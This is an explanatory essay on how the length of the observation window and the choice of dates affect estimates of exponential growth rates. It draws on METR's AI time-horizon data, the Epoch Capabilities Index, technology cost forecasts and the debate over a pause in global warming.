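# Measuring the growth rate of an exponential trend, and why short observation windows mislead

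## Growth rates, doubling times and how AI progress is measured

In an exponential trend, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The trend's speed is usually stated as a doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a software task the best AI models can complete. It gives a doubling time of about 196 days for data starting in 2019, 131 days for data from 2023 and 89 days for data from 2024. The data end on the same date in all three cases, yet the first figure implies that task length grows about 3.6-fold a year and the last about 17-fold.

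Researchers outside AI have long faced the difficulty of estimating a rate from a short run of imperfect measurements. Epidemiologists face it when they estimate how fast an infection is spreading from a few weeks of case counts, and economists face it when they track the falling price of a new technology.

### Exponential growth on a log scale

An invented series, the example series from here on, shows the arithmetic. It doubles every six months. Starting from 8, it reaches 16 after half a year, 32 after one year, 64 after a year and a half and 128 after two years. Its growth rate is two doublings per year. A quantity that starts at y₀ and has a growth rate of g doublings per year stands after t years at

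y(t) = y₀ × 2^(g × t)

and its doubling time in months is 12 divided by g. METR's three doubling times correspond to growth rates of about 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings per year. The conversion is worth doing, because doubling times can deceive the eye. A fall from 12 months to 11 barely changes the growth rate (from 1 to 1.09), while a fall from 4 months to 3 adds a whole doubling every year.

On an ordinary chart the example series hugs the bottom and then shoots upward, and the early years become unreadable. A log scale is an axis on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 8 to 16 takes up as much room as the step from 64 to 128. The logarithms to base 2 of the five values are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, one step up every half-year. The formula shows why this happens for every exponential. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

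log₂ y(t) = log₂ y₀ + g × t

which is the equation of a straight line whose slope is the growth rate.

Real readings scatter around the underlying trend, and this scatter is the noise. Errors in quantities of this kind tend to grow with the quantity, so it makes sense to state noise as a factor. The example series has six readings a year, each typically off by a factor of 1.5, so when the true value is 32, a typical reading is 21 or 48. On the log scale, that error is 0.58 of a doubling throughout the series. The window is the span of dates whose readings go into the estimate. METR's three doubling times come from three different windows.

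To get from scattered readings to one growth rate, analysts usually fit a line by least squares. For any candidate line, they measure the vertical distance from each reading to the line on the log scale, square the distances and add them up. The least-squares line is the one with the smallest sum. Its slope has a simple formula:

g = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(log₂ yᵢ − m) / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

Here tᵢ is the date of a reading, yᵢ its value, t̄ the average date and m the average of the logarithms. Because of the factor (tᵢ − t̄), a reading affects the slope more the further it lies from the middle of the window. Suppose the example series has only three readings, at 0, 6 and 12 months, with true values 8, 16 and 32. If the middle one is measured 1.5 times too high, at 24, the line moves up a little and the slope stays at 2 doublings a year. If the last one is measured 1.5 times too high, at 48, the slope rises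 to 2.6 and the doubling time drops from 6 months to 4.6.

### METR's time horizon

METR's data record each AI model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time skilled humans need to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One of the long tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies on past data, takes eight hours.

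The researchers timed professionals, who had about five years of experience on average, on most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is an average taken on the log scale. For the 21 tasks without human times, the researchers used estimates. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

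Models succeed often on short tasks and seldom on long ones. For each model the researchers fitted a curve to this decline:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In the formula, p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve gives h and β, the steepness of the decline. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success are roughly five times shorter. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes and, because the curve is symmetrical on the log scale, 20% of the time on tasks of about ten hours.

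A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also does not mean that the model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

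Finally, METR plots horizons against the models' release dates and fits a least-squares line to the logarithms of the horizons. The fit uses only frontier models, which in practice means those that beat every earlier model. In the original data, the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, nearly twelve doublings in about six years. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days.

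The horizon estimated for any single model is imprecise. The January 2026 table puts Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model, at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Much of that uncertainty is common to all the models. If the tasks in the suite happen to be easy for machines relative to their human length, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident of the slope than of any one model's horizon. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The slope would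 also be wrong if the error changed with task length, as it would if METR's stronger professionals had worked on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

Using a log scale also means assuming that equal ratios of human time are comparable steps for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR has meanwhile moved on from the January suite. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

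### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The second measure uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks scored from 0 to 100%. A benchmark is informative for only a few years, because its scores no longer distinguish the best models once they are all close to 100%, and a test hard enough for current models would have given every 2019 model a zero. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks (41 in its *Overview*) into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

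The technique, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, together with a slope α for how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

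The difficulties are estimated from the scores of models that took more than one test. If two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 90% on the easier and 50% on the harder, the formula puts the model's capability 22 points above the easier benchmark's difficulty and equal to the harder one's. The benchmarks are therefore 22 points apart. If a weaker model took only the easier test and scored 50%, its capability is 22 points below the first model's, and the formula predicts that it would score 10% on the harder test. Epoch AI solves for all capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

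The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, since adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty does not change any predicted score. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The number of points gained per year is therefore not meaningful by itself, but Epoch AI points out that a change in the slope relative to an earlier slope is.

Ho and colleagues found that the capability scores of the best models rose along a nearly straight line over time, even though the scores are calculated without using release dates. The time horizon follows a straight line only after taking logarithms. The two formulas suggest why. In METR's formula, success depends on log h minus log t, and in Epoch AI's, it depends on C minus D. Capability, C, plays the same role as the logarithm of the horizon, h, so adding a fixed number of points to C should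 multiply h by a fixed factor.

Whether it does so in practice is an empirical matter, and Ho and colleagues checked it on models that had both measures. A straight line from capability to log horizon fitted well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit):

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is in the paper's original units, in which the frontier rose by 0.55 a year. The formula converts that to a 7.6-fold yearly increase in the horizon, or a doubling about every four months. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, one doubling of the horizon corresponded to roughly 5 points on the index's present scale. A steady rise of 10 points a year would thus mean two doublings a year, the same growth rate as the example series. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before comparing them with the ECI.

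The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that modelling assumptions determine what counts as an equal step on the ECI, and that a speed-up in both measures could come from an artefact they share.

### Why the growth rate matters more than the level

A forecaster who extends a trend line can be wrong about its height or its slope. An error in height shifts the forecast date by the same amount whether the target is a day-long task or a year-long one. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimates that if all the measured horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the arrival date of a given capability would shift by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each.

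An error in the estimated growth rate causes a forecast error that grows over time. Suppose the example series doubles twice a year and someone estimates 2.2 doublings, a 10% error. The forecast will be 15% too high after one year, twice the true value after five years, and four times the true value after ten. A starting value 1.5 times too high would cause a larger forecast error at first, but after about three years the error from the growth rate would be larger.

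In METR's data, too, the projected date of a milestone depends more on the growth rate than on the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues use a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, as a milestone, which is five doublings above Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. Five doublings take 2.7 years at 196 days each, 1.8 years at 131 days and 1.2 years at 89 days, so the slowest and fastest rates give dates a year and a half apart. The interval around the 320 minutes is wide, but even at the slowest rate, starting from either end of it would move the date by only six to eight months. One of the paper's main authors later wrote for METR that the slope of the long-run trend is among the most important numbers to estimate, and that the exact horizon of any particular model is secondary.

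A METR researcher's forecasts for 2026 show how much the choice of doubling time matters. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that the best measured horizon was about five hours and had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making the forecasts, the researcher already thought they were much too conservative. With the 89-day doubling time, five hours would have grown to about 87 hours within a year.

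## How the error of a growth rate depends on the length of the window

METR's fastest doubling time, 89 days, comes from its shortest window, and its slowest, 196 days, from its longest. Chance can produce some of that gap, because noise changes the slope of a line fitted to two years of readings much more than the slope of a line fitted to six years. A short formula gives the size of this effect if the errors in the readings are independent. If errors carry over from one reading to the next, the formula can make the uncertainty look several times smaller than it is, and measuring more often may do little to reduce that uncertainty.

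### Independent errors

The formula starts from the least-squares slope, which is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the readings. The weight of each reading is its distance from the middle date, tᵢ − t̄, divided by the sum of all the squared distances. Suppose that every reading has a typical error of s on the log scale, and that knowing one error would not help anyone guess another. The variance of the slope, which is the square of its standard error, is then s² times the sum of the squared weights. Most of that expression cancels, which leaves

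variance of g = s² / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

The sum in the denominator grows when the readings lie further from the middle of the window and when there are more of them. For n readings at equal intervals, with the first at the start of a window of T years and the last at its end, the sum equals T² × n(n + 1) / (12(n − 1)). This gives

variance of g = 12 s² (n − 1) / (n (n + 1) T²)

A longer window usually contains more readings. At r readings a year, n is r × T, and unless n is small, (n − 1)/(n + 1) is close to 1. The variance is then about 12 s² / (r × T³), so the standard error falls as T to the power 3/2, and halving the window multiplies the error by about 2.8. A full power of T comes from leverage, because the same misreading at the end of a line tilts a long line less than a short one. The remaining half power comes from averaging over more readings. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998),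 in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give the same power of 3/2 for monthly environmental records such as ozone measurements.

In the example series, s is 0.58 of a doubling (a factor of 1.5) and there are six readings a year. The formula gives these results:

| Window | Readings | Standard error (doublings a year) | 95% range, growth rate | 95% range, doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
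| 1 year | 6 | 0.70 | 0.6 to 3.4 | 3.6 to 19 months |
| 2 years | 12 | 0.27 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 4.7 to 8.1 months |
| 4 years | 24 | 0.10 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 5.5 to 6.6 months |

Each range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the true growth rate of 2 doublings a year, and 95% of estimates would fall inside it. Two analysts, each with one year of data, could by chance alone report doubling times of 4 months and 15 months for the same steady trend.

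The ranges assume that the analyst already knows the size of the noise. An analyst who has to estimate it from the scatter of six readings needs a wider margin, 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the one-year range runs from 3 months to 17 years. With 24 readings the extra margin hardly matters.

Adding readings improves precision much less than lengthening the window. An analyst would need about 55 readings in one year, more than one a week, to match the precision of twelve readings over two years. More accurate readings would also work, but their typical error would have to fall from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 1.17. The noise assumed here is realistic for AI. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, 170 to 729 minutes, corresponds to a typical error of a factor of 1.45, although the part of that error shared by all the models affects the slope less.

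### Doubling times and annualised growth

The ranges for the growth rate are symmetrical around 2 doublings a year, but the ranges for the doubling time extend further above the true value of 6 months than below it. The one-year range extends 2.4 months below and 13 months above. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the growth rate, so raising the growth rate from 2 to 3 shortens the doubling time by two months, while lowering it from 2 to 1 lengthens the doubling time by six. As the growth rate approaches zero, the doubling time grows without limit.

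In a very short window, the range of doubling times can stop making sense. Half a year of the example series has three readings and a standard error of 1.65, so the 95% range for the growth rate runs from −1.2 to 5.2 doublings a year. Converted to doubling times, that range goes from doubling every 2.3 months, through no growth, to halving every ten months. An analyst does better to calculate the range for the growth rate first and then convert only its two ends.

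*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the number of parameters in frontier models, a measure of their size, doubles every 8.9 months, with a 95% range of 7.2 to 11.6. The upper limit is further from the estimate than the lower one, but the range of the corresponding growth rate, 1.03 to 1.67 doublings a year, is symmetrical around 1.35. For training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, the paper reports a doubling time of 5.3 months with a range of only 5.1 to 5.5. Both windows are about 14 years long and contain a similar number of models (40 and 47). The range for compute is narrower because the compute figures lie much closer to their fitted line, which makes s smaller.

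Doubling times can make the less certain of two estimates look more certain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's 95% ranges: 162 to 223 days for the whole period from 2019 to 2025, and 107 to 161 days for the data since 2023. The shorter window has the narrower range in days, at 54 against 61, but its range in growth rates is nearly twice as wide, at 1.1 doublings a year against 0.6. With equally frequent readings, the 3/2 power would predict a larger difference. One likely reason the difference is smaller is that frontier models appeared much less often before 2023, so the early years lengthen the window without adding many readings.

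Some AI series are about as uncertain as the example series is after one year. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for models that have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The estimated doubling time is 373 days, with a 95% range of 167 to 691 days, equivalent to between about half a doubling and just over two doublings a year.

Annualising the growth of a single quarter multiplies the measurement error by four. In three months the example series grows by half a doubling, a factor of 1.41. Measuring that growth takes one reading at each end of the quarter, each with a typical error of 0.58 of a doubling. The two errors combine to 0.58 × √2, or 0.83 of a doubling, a factor of 1.77. Multiplying the growth and its error by four gives an annual rate of 2 doublings with a standard error of 3.3.

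The effect looks more dramatic when people state annual growth as a multiple. The true multiple is 4. A quarter with a typical upward error shows growth by a factor of 2.5, which annualises to a factor of 40. An equal downward error gives a quarterly fall of 20%, which annualises to a fall of 60%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but annualising raises the quarter's error to the fourth power.

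### Errors that persist

So far, an error has affected one reading and then disappeared, like the error of someone who misreads a thermometer. The price of a chemical can behave differently. If a supplier closes and the price rises by 20%, next year's price starts from the new level, and no force need bring it back to the old line. Farmer and Lafond contrast these two cases for technology costs in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). If x is the logarithm of the quantity, a line with independent errors is

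xₜ = x₀ + μt + eₜ

and a random walk with drift is

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

In both formulas, μ is the average growth per step. The error eₜ in the line affects only the reading at time t. The shock nₜ in the random walk becomes part of every later value, so the shocks accumulate.

The natural estimate of μ in a random walk is the average of the observed steps. Adding up the steps cancels every reading between the first and the last:

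estimated μ = ((x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (xₘ − xₘ₋₁)) / m = (xₘ − x₀) / m

A series of a hundred readings thus gives the same estimate as its two endpoints. The error in the estimated growth per step is the sum of all the shocks divided by the number of steps, m. Independent shocks of typical size k partly cancel, so they add up to about k × √m. Over a window of T years, the standard error of the annual growth rate is therefore k × √m / T.

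Suppose the example series took a random step every two months, each the size of the earlier noise, a factor of 1.5 or 0.58 doublings. Over four years, the 24 steps typically add up to 0.58 × √24, or 2.9 doublings. Dividing by four years gives a standard error of 0.72 doublings a year, compared with 0.10 for independent errors. The 95% range for the doubling time becomes 3.5 to 20 months, roughly what one year of data gave with independent errors. For windows of one and two years, the standard errors are 1.4 and 1.0. The error now falls only with the square root of T, so halving the window multiplies it by 1.4 instead of 2.8. Reducing the standard error to 0.10 would take about 200 years of data.

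More frequent readings do not reduce the error in the growth rate, because they add points between the endpoints without changing the endpoints themselves. For a share price that follows a random walk with drift, the drift is the expected return, and Jacquier (2013) notes that only a longer calendar span makes its estimate more precise. Frequent sampling does improve the estimate of the volatility, the typical size of the fluctuations. If a share index has a volatility of 20% a year, the standard error of its average return after 25 years is still 4 percentage points, whether the prices are daily or yearly.

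The standard reference for this result is Merton's *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (1980). *On Estimating the Expected Rate of Return in Diffusion Price Models* (2010) points out that Merton's estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator, meaning that it picks the drift that makes the observed prices most probable. The imprecision therefore does not come from a crude choice of method.

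The size of the scatter around a least-squares line gives little warning that the readings follow a random walk. Over four years of the walk just described, the readings typically scatter around their fitted line by a factor of 1.7, which looks much like ordinary noise. An analyst who put that scatter into the formula for independent errors would report a standard error of 0.13 for the slope, when the true value is 0.77, about six times as large. The order of the deviations is a better clue, because in a random walk long runs of readings lie on the same side of the line.

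### Autocorrelation and effective sample size

Many series lie between these two extremes. Their deviations from the trend last for a while and then fade, as in weather, where one unusually warm day tends to follow another. The usual measure of this is the autocorrelation φ, the correlation between the deviation of one reading and that of the next. In the simplest model, each deviation is φ times the previous one plus a new independent error. The deviations are independent when φ is 0 and follow a random walk when φ is 1. If φ is 0.5 and one reading is 1.5 times the trend value, the next would be 1.22 times the trend value and the one after that 1.11 times, ignoring new errors.

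Weatherhead and colleagues show that autocorrelation multiplies the standard error of a slope by approximately

√((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))

for a given amount of scatter. The factor is 1.73 at φ = 0.5 and 3 at φ = 0.8. The same result can be stated as an effective sample size, the number of independent readings that would give the same precision:

effective n = n × (1 − φ) / (1 + φ)

At φ = 0.5, the 24 readings in the four-year window carry as much information as 8 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.10 to about 0.17. At φ = 0.8, they carry as much as fewer than 3. This last figure is rough because the approximation is designed for long records, but it shows that the number of readings may greatly overstate the information they contain.

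Doubling the number of readings within the same window does little to reduce the error, because readings closer together in time resemble each other more. In this model, an autocorrelation of 0.5 between readings two months apart implies one of 0.71 between readings one month apart. Monthly readings would give 48 data points in four years, but each would add so much less new information that the standard error would stay at about 0.17.

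When deviations from the trend are serially correlated, the fitted slope is still right on average. But the guide *Serial correlation* explains that the reported uncertainty can be far too small, and that spurious trends can look convincing on a chart. A few upward deviations near the end of a window look just like faster growth.

Weatherhead and colleagues calculate how many more years of monitoring are needed when errors are autocorrelated. Suppose the true trend is 5% per decade and the monthly readings scatter by 10%. With independent errors, 16.3 years of monthly data give a 90% chance of detecting the trend at the 95% confidence level. The same chance of detection requires 23.4 years of data if the autocorrelation is 0.5, and 33.3 years if it is 0.8. Someone who planned the monitoring programme without checking for autocorrelation could therefore expect an answer about 7 years too early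 in the first case and 17 years too early in the second.

Correcting for autocorrelation requires an estimate of φ. A few years of data are enough to measure the size of the scatter, but Weatherhead and colleagues warn that estimating φ takes much longer. In their example, an ozone record from Tateno has an autocorrelation of 0.32, and detecting a trend of 0.3% a year would take about 13.6 years. If the 0.32 were estimated from only two years of monthly data, the 95% range for the required time would be 9 to 20 years.

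The error also depends on the shape of the autocorrelation. Matalas and Sankarasubramanian (2003), in *Effect of persistence on trend detection via regression*, calculated the inflation of the variance for four kinds of noise in river flow and similar records. In the simple model above, the effect of a shock fades by the same factor at every step. With fractional Gaussian noise, another of the four, the effect can fade so slowly that readings far apart are still correlated, and a correction based only on neighbouring readings then misses part of the error.

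### A test on 53 technologies

To test whether the noise in real technology trends behaves like a random walk, Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant. Most of these are chemicals, and the rest include transistors, hard disks, solar panels, DNA sequencing, television sets and milk. Their rates of improvement vary widely. The price of solar modules fell by about 10% a year, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year.

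The researchers backtested forecasts for each technology by estimating the rate from the cost changes just before a past date, extending it forward and comparing the forecast with what followed. They deliberately kept their standard window short, at five yearly changes (six years of data), which allowed 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

The random walk makes a definite prediction about the size of the errors. For a forecast τ years ahead from a window of m yearly steps, the error has two parts. Future shocks contribute a variance of K² × τ, where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The estimated rate has a variance of K²/m, and because the forecaster multiplies that rate by τ, its error contributes K² × τ²/m. Together they give

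forecast error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With m = 5, most of the variance in a one-year forecast comes from the coming year's shock. At five years, when the forecast horizon equals the window length, future shocks and the error in the estimated rate contribute equally. At 20 years, the error in the estimated rate accounts for 80% of the variance, and the typical forecast error is ten times K. A window of 16 steps would reduce that forecast error to 6.7 times K. Even if the rate were known exactly, the error would still be 4.5 times K, because future shocks are unpredictable.

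A short window also makes K harder to estimate, since the forecaster has to use the same few steps. Measuring errors relative to the estimated K, as Farmer and Lafond do, multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 for five steps and 1.15 for sixteen. With three steps it is infinite, because the forecaster will sometimes see three nearly equal changes and conclude that the technology has almost no noise.

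The observed errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as those of the simple random walk. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each yearly change share part of its shock with the previous year's:

xₜ − xₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

In this version, a good year tends to follow a good year. Setting θ to 0.63, which gives a correlation of about 0.45 between consecutive changes, reproduced the errors at almost all horizons. The correlation makes the estimated rate even less reliable, because consecutive changes share some of the same random variation. For windows that are not too short, it raises the standard error by a factor of about 1.4.

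The value 0.63 is less certain than the general pattern. When the researchers estimated θ separately for each technology and took a weighted average, they got 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low to explain the forecast errors. They attribute this to the data series, which are often only 15 or 20 points long, too short to estimate θ well.

Forecasts improved steadily as the window grew from 4 to 16 yearly steps. If growth rates had changed often, older data would at some point have made the forecasts worse, but this did not happen within that range. Some series contain breaks in trend, but across the sample longer windows helped more than they hurt. This is the best evidence in the study for using more history, although the data are technology costs, and those technologies improved far more slowly than recent AI models.

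The random walk also forecast better than the line with independent errors, especially over short horizons. A random-walk forecast starts from the latest value and assumes no return to the line, while extending the line implies that a technology currently ahead of it will fall back. The result is therefore evidence that deviations from the trend persist, though it does not prove this for any single technology. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that most of their series are much too short for standard statistical tests to distinguish the two models.

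The selection of technologies may make the forecasts look better than they should, because the researchers used each technology's full history to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They excluded thirteen technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar. Even so, the remaining technologies tended to progress slightly more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years, where there is little data.

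The study also found that faster technologies are noisier. Across the 53 series, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the annual rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. For a fast technology, the standard error after m years is therefore about 0.76/√m times the rate, or a third of the rate after five years and a fifth after sixteen. Because doubling the rate also doubles the noise, measuring a fast technology's growth rate to a given relative precision takes as long as measuring a moderately fast one's. Solar modules had a yearly decline of 0.10 and a K of 0.15, so their standard error after 33 years was still 0.026, a quarter of the rate.

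### The noise in AI series

AI capability series probably contain both kinds of noise. Some of the error in a time horizon is independent, because a model may succeed on a few borderline tasks by luck, which has no effect on the next model's attempts.

Shocks to the underlying progress may well persist, as they do in a random walk. When a developer finds a better training method, later models keep the benefit, and other developers often copy it. But to the extent that capabilities depend on compute, they should tend to return to a trend, because training compute has stayed close to its own exponential line for years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that 46% of the growth in time horizons came from better algorithms and the rest from more compute.

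Measurement errors can also persist from one model to the next, because all models attempt largely the same tasks and a quirk of the task suite can affect several neighbouring models in the same way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian examined six models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, a range in which longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Fitting a more flexible curve changed these models' horizons substantially and moved some outside METR's 95% intervals. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. Such errors do not average out as the formula for independent errors assumes, because the affected models were also released close together.

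Small random steps in the underlying trend can add substantially to the error of a growth rate if their effects persist. Suppose the example series keeps its independent reading error of a factor of 1.5, and the trend also takes a random step of a factor of 1.1 every two months. The standard error of the fitted slope rises from 0.70 to about 0.8 in a one-year window, but it doubles from 0.10 to 0.21 in a four-year window. As the window grows, the steps' contribution to the standard error shrinks much more slowly than that of the reading errors, so the steps dominate after a few years. They would be almost impossible to see on a chart, because each step is much smaller than the scatter of the readings.

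Published ranges for AI growth rates do not show how large this component is. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits the models' abilities as a smooth function of release date and finds a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. The paper describes its ranges as too narrow because it treats the human completion times as exact. It also does not test whether the successors of a model above the curve tend to be above it too. If they do, the range should be wider still.

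Testing for autocorrelation takes more data than AI series yet provide. With 24 readings, an estimated autocorrelation has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.9. Across that range, autocorrelation multiplies the slope's standard error by anything from 1.1 to 4.4. Frontier models also appear at irregular intervals, so neighbouring readings may be two weeks or six months apart, and a single value of φ does not describe both cases.

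For AI data, the formula for independent errors therefore gives a lower limit on the uncertainty. Even then, a single year of the example series leaves a range of doubling times from 3.6 to 19 months, unless the analyst combines it with earlier knowledge of the trend. If the errors instead followed a pure random walk with steps as large as the reading noise, even four years of data would leave the doubling time about that uncertain. Nobody has yet measured where the AI series lie between these two cases.

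## How the choice of start and end dates changes the result

The standard errors in the previous section apply only when the analyst fixes the window before seeing the data, but analysts often choose the dates after looking at the chart. Including or excluding one odd reading at either end of the window can change the estimated growth rate a great deal. Anyone who tries several windows and reports the most striking one will find changes in growth rate even when the underlying trend is steady.

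### Readings at the ends of the window

The first and last readings have the largest weights in the least-squares slope. For n equally spaced readings over T years, the last one has a weight of

w = 6(n − 1) / (n(n + 1)T)

and the estimated growth rate rises by w for every doubling by which that reading is too high. The six readings in one year of the example series have weights of −0.71, −0.43, −0.14, 0.14, 0.43 and 0.71. If the last reading is twice its true value, the estimate goes from 2.0 to 2.7 doublings a year, and the doubling time drops from 6 months to 4.4. The same error in the fourth reading would raise the estimate only to 2.14. In a four-year window the last reading has a weight of 0.06, so doubling it gives an estimate of 2.06 and a doubling time of 5.8 months.

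An error in the first reading has the opposite effect. If that reading is double the true value, the one-year estimate falls to 1.3 doublings a year, a doubling time of more than nine months. Once the window moves past the bad reading, growth appears to speed up although the trend has not changed.

Analysts often recalculate a trend because the latest reading is surprising, which can also bias the result. Suppose an analyst refits the one-year trend only when the newest reading is at least 1.5 times its true value. Such readings are too high by 0.89 of a doubling on average, so the refitted trends average 2.6 doublings a year when the true rate is two.

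AI prices are a real example of how the end date can change the result. Developers charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text, and Epoch AI tracks the lowest price for a given level of performance. Matching the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, $6.00 in June, $2.19 in September and $0.12 in December. A least-squares line through these four prices falls about 900-fold a year, the top of the 9- to 900-fold range that Epoch AI reports for different benchmarks and performance levels. The December price is for Phi 4, a small Microsoft model. If the data end in September instead, the line falls 31-fold a year.

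### Windows chosen after looking at the data

Choosing among windows can produce a misleading rate even when no single estimate is badly wrong. If we estimate the growth rate for each of four separate years of the example series, with a standard error of 0.70, the fastest year will show 2.7 doublings on average and the slowest 1.3, although the true rate is 2 throughout. The chance that at least one of the four estimates falls outside the 95% range is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%.

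More often, the analyst keeps the end date at the present and moves the start date. Four years of data, or 24 readings, allow 19 start dates that leave at least six readings. The 95% range from any one of these windows has a 5% chance of missing the true growth rate, but the chance that at least one of the 19 ranges misses it is roughly 30%. It would be 62% if the windows did not overlap. An analyst who reports only the most extreme window, with its usual 95% range, therefore understates the uncertainty several times over.

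The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the permitted error rate by the number of windows. With four separate one-year windows, each range must extend 2.5 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. The correction is too strict for windows that overlap heavily, and simulation works better for them. In practice, it is harder to know how many windows the analyst looked at, because a published chart usually shows only one.

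### The supposed pause in global warming

Climate scientists argued for years over a trend that depended on its start date. The year 1998 was exceptionally hot, partly because of a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that temporarily raises global temperatures. Some commentators claimed that the planet had stopped warming since then. Easterling and Wehner (2009), in *Is the climate warming or cooling?*, found no significant trend from 1998 to 2008, but a strong and significant upward trend when they started in 1999.

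The same record contained earlier flat periods that had attracted less attention. Easterling and Wehner found no trend from 1977 to 1985 or from 1981 to 1989, though both periods lie within the substantial warming of 1975 to 2008. In climate model simulations with little reduction in emissions, they also found a falling trend in about 10% of the ten-year periods in the first half of this century, even without simulated volcanic eruptions. In one simulation, temperatures fell slightly from 2016 to 2031 but still ended the century about 4°C higher.

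The argument went on well after 2009. Risbey and colleagues (2018) counted more than two hundred articles in the climate literature about a "pause" or "hiatus". Most of them compared the trend over a decade or two with the trend over another period or with model projections. In 2016, Fyfe and colleagues claimed that warming was significantly slower from 2001 to 2014 than from 1972 to 2000. In HadCRUT4, one of the main temperature records, the rate fell from 0.017°C a year in the earlier period to 0.003°C a year in the later one.

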